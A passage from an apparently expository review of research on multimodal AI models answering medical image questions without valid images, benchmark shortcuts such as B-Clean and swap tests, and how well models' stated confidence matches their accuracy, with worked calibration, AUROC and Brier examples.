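It is not clear that the problem has gone away in later models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on medical images, documents and video. They paired each question with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black rectangle. Under an ordinary prompt, the models answered when they should not have on 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs. Because only three quarters of the inputs were invalid, this means the models answered about 76% to 100% of the invalid ones.

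Asadi and colleagues also examined which diseases a model invents. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, though none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and a missing diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Common answers included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

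Most moles are harmless, so a model that often diagnoses melanoma without being given an image is biased toward serious disease. But the prompt asked for a diagnosis, which encourages the model to give one, and the team tested only one model. Ahmed and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, which is that people publish medical images mostly because they show something notable, so moles in training collections tend to be far more alarming than most moles people have.

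### A skin photograph that fails to upload

Suppose a woman photographs a mole on her back and asks a health app what it is, but her connection drops and the question arrives without the photo. The model's reply depends partly on how the app passes on her question. If the model receives only her sentence, it may well reply that it cannot see a photo. But many apps assemble the request automatically, and the resulting text may refer to an attachment that never arrived. Asadi and colleagues tested almost exactly this case with Gemini 3 Pro, which often replied with a diagnosis.

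If the model diagnoses melanoma, its reply will probably mention an irregular border and uneven color, because descriptions of melanoma usually do. The woman may be frightened for a week and take up an urgent appointment that somebody else needed. The opposite error is worse, because if she has a melanoma and the model answers "normal" without examining her photo, she may put off seeing a doctor.

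Unlike a patient with an MRI, she can look at the mole and compare it with the description, but a doctor who later sees only the app's summary can't. The error is harder to catch if the app sends last month's photo instead of today's, because the model does receive a picture of skin and may describe it correctly. The simplest safeguard against a lost file is for the app to confirm that the photo has arrived before it sends the question.

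### High scores without the images

Models can also score well on medical image tests without the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six public benchmarks, first with the images and then without them, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top.

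This ratio exaggerates the result because blind guessing also earns points. The team used only the yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. Random guessing gets half of those right, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On the two benchmarks below, which cover microscopy and general medicine, questions have five options and guessing gets about 20% right. The figures without images come from counts that Asadi and colleagues give later in the paper.

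| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

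Asadi and colleagues write that every model's score without images was higher than the number of points it gained when given them. On these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 37 points from the images on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run. Even without the images, every model in the table did much better than guessing.

The team trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On held-out questions, the 3-billion-parameter model beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

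The text-only model had trained on 100,000 similar questions, so it could learn which answers the question writers tended to mark as correct. Radiologists aren't trained on the answer patterns of one benchmark. The result doesn't make the model a better radiologist, since it can't take a patient's X-ray as input. It does discredit ReXVQA as a measure of how well anyone reads chest X-rays, along with any claim that a model beat radiologists on that benchmark because it read the images better.

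Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean. Every model first takes the test without images. The researchers then delete each question that any of the models got right, and compare the models with images on the rest. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. Some of these questions were removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions.

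After B-Clean removed every question that any model in the comparison had answered correctly without the image, GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%. These scores are close to chance, but the filter also selects for questions on which the models guess wrong without the image, so the drop exaggerates how little they use the images. On the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 52.3% and GPT-5.1 41.1%. Neither had answered any of these correctly without the image, so both must have been getting some information from it.

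### Asking for a guess

Benchmark designers already looked for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silent removal, in which the model receives the usual prompt without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark, GPT-5.1 was more accurate with silent removal in 23 categories, more accurate when asked to guess in 5, and equally accurate in 2.

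This seems odd, because the guess prompt only adds information. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when it is told the image is missing. When it answers as if the image were there, they think it also uses patterns in the benchmark that it would not cite as reasons. If they are right, designers who screened their questions with guess prompts left in many that a model can answer without the image.

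Whatever the cause, it is sound to conclude that a benchmark should have to pass the silent test too. The account of two ways of working is less certain because it is based on one model's answers, and the guess prompt also included an instruction for the model to write out its reasoning, which could change the answer by itself. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

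In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labeled a reply given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model replied that it could not answer. They also reworded each question four times. Sometimes a small change in wording changed the label for the same question and image, which gave them closely matched pairs with opposite labels.

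They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the numbers inside the model as it processes the image, the question and its reply. On VQA-RAD, probes trained on the matched pairs were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the replies was right 62% and 59% of the time. So the models' internal states contain some information about whether an answer would have been the same without the image. Another probe, which used the difference between the internal numbers with and without the image, reached 96–97%. That figure is less impressive because the label itself depends on how similar the two replies are, and similar replies tend to produce similar internal numbers.

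The probes worked less well on the other benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that this is because mirages have two sources. The model may answer from the text without engaging with the image, or it may build something like a false image internally and answer from that. Removing giveaway wording from training data might help with text-driven mirages but not with false images. They offer this as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work. Their labels are also only a stand-in for real mirages, because a model that reads an X-ray correctly still counts as mirage-like if it would have guessed the same answer without the image.

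### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

None of this shows that a model ignores an image it does receive. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim this, and Gemini 3 Pro's 40-point gain on MedXpertQA-MM would be hard to explain if it were true. To test whether a model uses an image, researchers have to replace it with a different one, because removing it only shows what the model does without an image.

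In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether a chest X-ray shows a certain finding. When a system answered one of these finding questions correctly, they swapped in another patient's X-ray. In one version, the finding was present or absent in both X-rays, so the right answer stayed the same. In the other, it was present in only one of them, so the right answer changed. A system that reads the X-rays should change its answer only in the second version.

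| System | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |

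LLaVA-Med-7B, a model trained for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding changed. The other systems clearly used the image, although about half of their correct answers did not change after a swap that should have reversed them.

A model can fail to change its answer because it misread the new X-ray, so these failures don't show that the models ignore the image half the time. The image-only classifier sees no question text and cannot answer from the wording, but it too failed to change about 40% of its answers, because it misread the new X-rays. Gemma-4-26B's figure is only 6 points lower, so most of its failures could also be misreadings.

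Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a language model that received only the questions. It scored 55.3% over the whole set, more than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral-Small-4-119B. On a block of questions in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B because it nearly always answered yes. On the questions that need the image, Gemma-4-26B scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only model. Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and got 86% and 82% right, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

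The team then blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal models that use the image. Covering an equal area elsewhere changed fewer. The low figures suggest that the models often rely on something other than the marked evidence, but this inference needs caution because two radiologists who took the same test also kept most of their correct answers. One changed 38% and the other only 13%. Answers could stay the same because the rest of an X-ray often contains clues and some of the marked boxes were inaccurate.

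The audit included no closed models such as GPT or Gemini. The swap test requires only a model's answers, so anyone with access to those models could run it on them.

### Blank mammograms and missing slices

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on grading mammograms by BI-RADS, the scale from 0 to 6 that radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. The models could also answer "none of the above", which became the right answer when the researchers replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph, a blank gray image or nothing at all.

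| Model | Declined on real mammograms | Declined on invalid or missing images |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% |

The two medically trained models did worst. MedGemma-4B gave a grade every time the mammogram was missing, with an average stated confidence of about 95 out of 100. Qwen2-VL-7B turned down invalid images, but it also turned down most of the real mammograms. Only InternVL3-8B distinguished well between real and invalid images, and it still graded the real ones poorly. None of the four graded real mammograms as accurately as a rule that always gives the most common category. These are small models, and the result doesn't carry over to the leading ones.

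Having no evidence at all is also the easy case. A patient is more likely to upload real images that miss the problem, such as a few slices from the wrong part of an MRI. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on 90 patients with brain tumors. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had metastases from cancers elsewhere. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis. The models could answer "unsure".

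The team removed every slice that showed the tumor or the swelling around it. On scans taken with contrast dye, MedGemma-27B still named a tumor type in 76.1% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 58.9%, Qwen3-VL-32B in 31.1% and GPT-5.4 in 26.7%. A neuroradiologist who looked at 30 of the reduced scans chose "unsure" every time. The models did respond to the missing slices, however. GPT-5.4 answered "unsure" on only 3.3% of the complete scans but on 73.3% of the reduced ones. An explicit reminder that it could answer "unsure" raised this to 80%.

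Khoramfar and colleagues also made changes that should not affect the diagnosis. Presenting the slices in reverse order changed GPT-5.4's answer for 5.6% of patients on the contrast scans and 14.4% on T2 scans, another type of MRI. For MedGemma-27B the figures were 23.9% and 48.9%. Listing metastasis before glioblastoma in the instructions changed up to 67.8% of MedGemma-27B's answers and up to 11.1% of GPT-5.4's. The team set the temperature to 0, but some of the smaller changes could still be variation between runs. MedGemma-27B's are too large for that, so the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt decided many of its answers.

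### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues, writing in October 2026, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability. Compare the best possible model with the best possible model that never looks at the image. Ahmed and colleagues show that the gap between their average penalties is

penalty without the image − penalty with the image = I(answer; image | question)

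The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. It is small when most answers are predictable. Suppose that 95% of the training answers to "Is there a collapsed lung?" are "no". A model that ignores the X-ray and assigns "no" a 95% probability has an average penalty of 0.29 bits per question, so reading the X-ray perfectly could lower the penalty by at most that much. If the answers were evenly split, it could lower the penalty by a full bit. Training therefore does the least to make a model use the image for rare findings, which are often the ones a patient most needs it to detect.

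The training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't trained to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it answers as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. This is an assumption, though it fits the lean toward serious disease in the model's answers.

As a remedy, they trained ten open models on the missing cases. Each training question appeared with its real image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field, and the correct response was to decline in all but the first case. Mirage rates on invalid inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. General training in refusal did not have this effect. However, the models also declined some valid images, between 3.5% and 25% of them in four training runs of one model.

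Most of the remaining mirages involved an image that was the wrong one but of the type the question called for. No model could avoid some of these mistakes. If a hospital's software attaches another patient's chest X-ray to a question about pneumonia, the question still makes sense, and the model can read the X-ray perfectly and still report on the wrong person.

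## Confidence compared with accuracy

The second premise of the argument for danger is that a model sounds as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. Chatbots seldom state their confidence as a number, so to test this, researchers ask them for one, usually a percentage or a score out of 5 or 10, and compare it with how often the answers are right. On medical images, they have mostly found that stated confidence exceeds accuracy, often by 20 percentage points or more. Results are more mixed on whether models are less confident when they are wrong.

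### One hundred scans

Suppose that model A reads 100 scans, gets 70 right and states 90% confidence every time. It is overconfident by 20 points. The usual measure of such a mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and calculate

calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

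All of model A's answers fall into one bin, so its calibration error is 1 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

This overconfidence is easy to correct. Anyone who has counted model A's mistakes can replace every "90%" with "70%", which reduces the calibration error to zero. The new label is more useful to a patient, but 30 of the readings are still wrong and have the same label as the 70 correct ones.

Model B also reads 70 of the 100 scans correctly. Its stated confidence is 95% on 60 scans, of which it reads 57 (95%) correctly, and 32.5% on the other 40, of which it reads 13 (32.5%) correctly, so its calibration error is also zero. But if a hospital accepts only readings with at least 90% confidence and sends the other 40 scans to a radiologist, it accepts 60 readings, of which 3 (5%) are wrong. With model A, any cut-off accepts either all 100 readings, of which 30 are wrong, or none.

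What model B has and model A lacks is discrimination, which researchers usually measure by AUROC. They take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Model B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs, and the two tie in 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,539 + 261) ÷ 2,100 = 0.86. For model A every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The half credit matters because models tend to repeat the same few confidence values. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints a formula that gives no credit for ties, under which model A's AUROC would be zero.

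A third measure, the Brier score, depends on both calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model with accuracy a that states a confidence of a on every answer scores a × (1 − a), or 0.21 at 70% accuracy. A model that scores worse than this baseline would have done better to state its average accuracy every time.

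| | Model A | Model A, relabeled | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Calibration error is the figure papers report most, but it ignores direction. A model whose confidence is 10 points below its accuracy scores the same as one whose confidence is 10 points above. Calibration error is also unreliable in small tests. If a bin holds only four answers, its accuracy depends largely on chance, and chance deviations in either direction add to the error.

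### Eight open models on radiology questions

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open general-purpose models on 2,012 questions about 799 medical images from three public datasets. A third were yes-or-no questions, and the rest were open-ended, asking for details such as the organ shown or the abnormality. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 2 to 38 billion parameters, so they are probably much smaller than the leading commercial models.

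In the study's main results, confidence is the share of 20 replies to the same question that match the model's most common answer, rather than the confidence the model states. A model that gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 has a confidence of 95%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.34 | 0.61 |
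| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.29 | 0.63 |

All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. When Byun and colleagues compared neighboring sizes within each family, separately for each type of question, calibration improved in 8 comparisons and worsened in 7. Discrimination fell with every step up in size in all three families. This may be because larger models repeat their answers more often whether or not they are right, as the larger Qwen models did.

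One of these results is a real example of model A. On the 355 yes-or-no questions in the SLAKE benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer almost every time a question was repeated, and it was right on 80.3% of the questions. Its calibration error was therefore 0.20 and its AUROC was 0.50, so repeating the questions did not help the researchers identify which answers were wrong.

Part of the gap on open questions may come from the marking. Byun and colleagues had a small language model decide whether each open answer matched the reference standard. In a sample weighted toward disputed answers, it rejected 19 of the 77 that a human expert accepted, and accepted 6 of the 48 that the expert rejected. This strictness would make the models look less accurate, and so more overconfident, than they were. Yes-or-no questions leave much less room for such disputes, and all eight models were overconfident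 on those too, by 7 to 22 points.

Byun and colleagues also asked for confidence directly, in six ways. In four, they asked for a percentage, a phrase such as "almost certain", three guesses with a probability each, or a rating in a second question. In the other two, they told the model to reason first or warned it that it would be punished for confident mistakes. None of the six helped consistently, and the threat of punishment slightly worsened the largest Qwen model's calibration on open questions.

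The conclusion that step-by-step reasoning offers little or no benefit seems too sweeping. It rests on an average over the three mid-sized models. Reasoning clearly helped the Qwen family, though it made InternVL3-2B slightly worse. For Qwen3-VL-32B on open questions, reasoning before each of the 20 answers cut the calibration error from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.77. The two smaller Qwen models also improved.

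Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in other small models. Du and colleagues put 1,179 closed questions to four open models, two of them trained for medicine, and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The average AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

### What relabeling can repair

Replacing model A's "90%" with "70%" is a crude form of recalibration. A standard method, Platt scaling, does the same for a model that states many different numbers. It passes each one through a curve:

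new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × old confidence + b))

Researchers choose a and b so that the new numbers fit a set of cases with known answers as well as possible. They then apply the same curve to new cases, without changing the model.

Byun and colleagues used this method to reduce the calibration error of stated confidence, averaged over the mid-sized models, from 0.24 to 0.04 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones. These reductions were far larger than any change of prompt achieved. The AUROC did not change. For Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions, it was 0.600 both before and after.

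Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged because, as long as a is positive, a higher old confidence always becomes a higher new one, so every answer keeps its place in the ranking. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a wrong diagnosis and 80% to a right one, Platt scaling may turn these into 70% and 55%, but the wrong diagnosis still ranks above the right one. To raise the AUROC, Byun and colleagues had to add a second signal, an estimate of whether the answer depended on the image.

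Platt scaling also needs labeled cases from the task the model will be used for. If model A is right on 70% of chest X-rays and 40% of wrist X-rays, a curve fitted to the chest X-rays will leave it overconfident by 30 points on wrist X-rays. A hospital can collect labeled cases for each task it cares about, but a patient using a chatbot gets an uncorrected confidence number, if the chatbot gives one at all.

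### Skin photographs, wrists and bone tumors

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, September 2026) came closer to everyday use because its images were phone photographs submitted by members of the public. It gave 318 such cases to three cheap or mid-priced models: GPT-4o-mini (2024), Gemini 3 Flash Preview (late 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (early 2026). Each model listed up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5, as three dermatologists had already done for every case.

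The models' confidence in their first diagnosis hardly varied, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. Dolphin and Knowles used the dermatologists' own confidence as a measure of how hard each case was, and correlated it with the models' confidence. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A clinic that referred patients only when the model's confidence was low would have missed most of the cases that dermatologists found difficult.

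Diagnoses that the models rated higher were more likely to match a dermatologist's. Of the diagnoses that Gemini rated 5 out of 5, 67% had been listed by at least one dermatologist, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. But this trend includes the models' first, second and third choices. A model that always rated its first choice 4 and its third choice 2 would produce the same trend without distinguishing easy cases from hard ones.

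The study's finding that the models were overconfident is less secure than its finding that their confidence ratings were flat. The first depends on Dolphin and Knowles reading 5 out of 5 as 100%, when a model might use it to mean only "very likely". It also depends on judging correctness by other dermatologists' opinions, which often differed. The finding of flat ratings doesn't depend on either choice. But a case that is hard for a dermatologist may be easy for a model, so a correlation near zero is weaker evidence than an AUROC near 0.5 would be.

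Models from 2024 gave even less useful confidence scores. Radiologists in Oldenburg, Germany, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models classified 50%, 50% and 55% of the children correctly, where chance would give 50%. Gemini stated a confidence of 90 on 99.4% of the images. Claude's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

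GPT-4o's confidence averaged 56.1 when it was right and 65.4 when it was wrong. It mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if it had been asked how likely a fracture was rather than how sure it was of its answer. Haupt and colleagues allowed for this possibility by converting each answer and its confidence into a single score for how likely a fracture was. The scores were no better than chance at ranking images with fractures above images without them, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52.

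These models could not have achieved good discrimination, because a reader who is guessing can't tell which guesses are right. They could still have been almost perfectly calibrated by stating 50% every time, which would have shown users that the readings were worthless. The X-rays did contain the necessary information. A small specialist network, which the team had trained on other children from the same collection, ranked the children with an AUROC of 0.91, and its probabilities broadly matched the share who had a fracture.

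In *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Arun, Park and colleagues (2026) used the public websites, as a patient would. They uploaded 257 bone X-rays, 176 with a tumor and 81 normal, to ChatGPT 5.3, from early 2026, and to two versions of X-ray Interpreter, one based on GPT-4.1 and one on Gemini. ChatGPT listed the right diagnosis first for 83 of the 176 tumors (47%), the GPT-4.1 version for 52 (30%) and the Gemini version for 90 (51%). These figures come from the results for each type of tumor and are somewhat lower than the overall figures in the paper's summary. Average confidence over all the X-rays was 85% for ChatGPT, 91% for the GPT-4.1 version and 89% for the Gemini version, so the least accurate tool was also the most confident. ChatGPT never named Ewing sarcoma, an aggressive cancer that mostly affects children and young adults, although 29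 of the X-rays showed it.

All three tools were more confident when they reported no tumor (92% to 96%) than when they reported one (84% to 88%). Arun and colleagues regard this as overconfidence about missed tumors. That worry is reasonable for the GPT-4.1 tool, which missed about 30% of tumors. But the comparison seems to include the normal X-rays, on which "no tumor" was the right answer, so it doesn't show that the tools were most confident when they had missed a tumor.

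### High scores on nearly everything

Many patients now read their radiology reports online and ask a chatbot to explain them, a task that involves only text, not images. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 real reports. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and a July 2025 version of Grok 4. Each model answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. On a sample of 1,200, its grades matched the consensus of four radiologists 90.5% of the time.

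Grok's answers were accurate and complete 94.9% of the time, Claude's 93.8% and GPT-4o mini's 83.9%. Of the 12,000 answers, 146 contained clinically significant errors, and the models had given 129 of those (88%) a confidence score of 8 or higher. These included all 7 of Grok's answers with such errors, 106 of GPT-4o mini's 113 and 16 of Claude's 26. Shin and colleagues conclude that the scores are an unreliable guide to safety.

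The 88% means little without the matching figure for all answers. The paper's error rates imply that about 99% of GPT-4o mini's answers, 97% of Claude's and nearly all of Grok's had a rating of at least 8, so high ratings were slightly less common among the dangerous answers than among all answers.

Claude rated roughly 3% of its answers below 8, and those answers contained 10 of its 26 serious errors. A serious error was more than ten times as likely in that group as in the rest. A hospital that had staff check those answers could have caught more than a third of the serious errors, but the other 16 would have reached patients with a high score. These are small numbers from an old model, but they show that a confidence score can be worth acting on when it is unusually low, even if it is nearly useless on average. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.12 with the quality of its answers.

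### Where calibration is good

The main evidence against the second premise comes from written questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

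| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These errors are far smaller than those on images. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but clearly worse calibrated. Within the GPT-5 family, the largest model was the best calibrated, unlike in Byun and colleagues' open models. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0.10 because it is underconfident. Boie and colleagues' claim that an error of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten therefore doesn't follow.

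Low calibration error is easier to achieve on easy questions. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 0.04 if it gets 91% of exam questions right, but 0.40 if it gets 55% of scans right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models on reasoning tasks, found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest, which is the pattern such rigid confidence would produce.

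In the Charité study, dermatology questions had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error of all 20 specialties. Their calibration error averaged 0.041, compared with 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, the worst specialty. These were written exam questions, so the result does not show that patients can trust a chatbot's confidence about a skin problem. Dolphin and Knowles found that confidence scarcely changed from case to case on real photographs.

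Some of the good results came from harder questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a July benchmark of 15 model versions, GPT-5 at its high setting got only 76% of the questions right. Its calibration error was 0.08 and its Brier score was 0.12, well below the 0.18 it would have scored by stating 76% confidence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same accuracy and a Brier score of 0.10. Both models' confidence must have been higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, had a calibration error of 0.34, and its Brier score was far worse than if it had stated its average accuracy every time.

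Medical images seem harder to judge than such questions. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. Every case included ultrasound images, and some also included CT, MRI or X-rays. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other three models date from August to November 2025. The table covers each model's first answer, and the last column gives the score the model would get if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every case.

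| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

All four models scored worse than the baseline, including GPT-5, which had beaten it comfortably in *ConfidenceBench* at the same high reasoning setting. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had AUROCs of around 0.7, clearly above chance. Claude's confidence was much too high overall but tended to be lower when it was wrong, and Platt scaling can largely correct this kind of overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four, but its confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

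The contrast between Gemini and the others may be partly luck. With 94 cases the margins of error are wide, and when Han and colleagues averaged each model's stated confidence over 20 runs, the AUROCs of the three newer models were almost equal, between 0.64 and 0.66. These are probably the better estimates. They mean that a randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. So the second premise, as stated, is too strong for these models. They tended to be more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small for anyone to rely on in a single case.

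### Newer models and legal questions

The models Han and colleagues studied are about a year old, and the evidence on stated confidence in newer ones comes from outside medicine. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question answering, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, while its answers were right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other material. Greater accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee better calibration, and one company's model can be much better calibrated than another's.

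In law, as in medicine, an expert can check the answers but the person asking usually can't. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI on legal cases. Accuracy fell on cases under modern statutes, but average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. ChatGPT was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence and the fewest confident errors, so high confidence is a fault only when accuracy doesn't match it.

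*Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) reports a more recent legal test, in which GPT-6 Luna had to choose the holding (the legal rule a court laid down) that fitted a passage. In some questions the correct holding was not among the options, and the right response was to decline. The model chose a wrong holding in 60% of those cases, with an average confidence of 91%. Its calibration error over 1,000 questions was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models, which return probabilities instead of text.

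Even so, GPT-6 Luna's confidence had some practical value. Discarding every answer below 90% confidence reduced its wrong answers to about the same level as letting a decision model veto answers. But the researchers needed labeled questions to find that cutoff. Someone with a single scan and a reply of "90% confident" cannot tell whether that is high or low for the model.

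## Why models sound surer than they should

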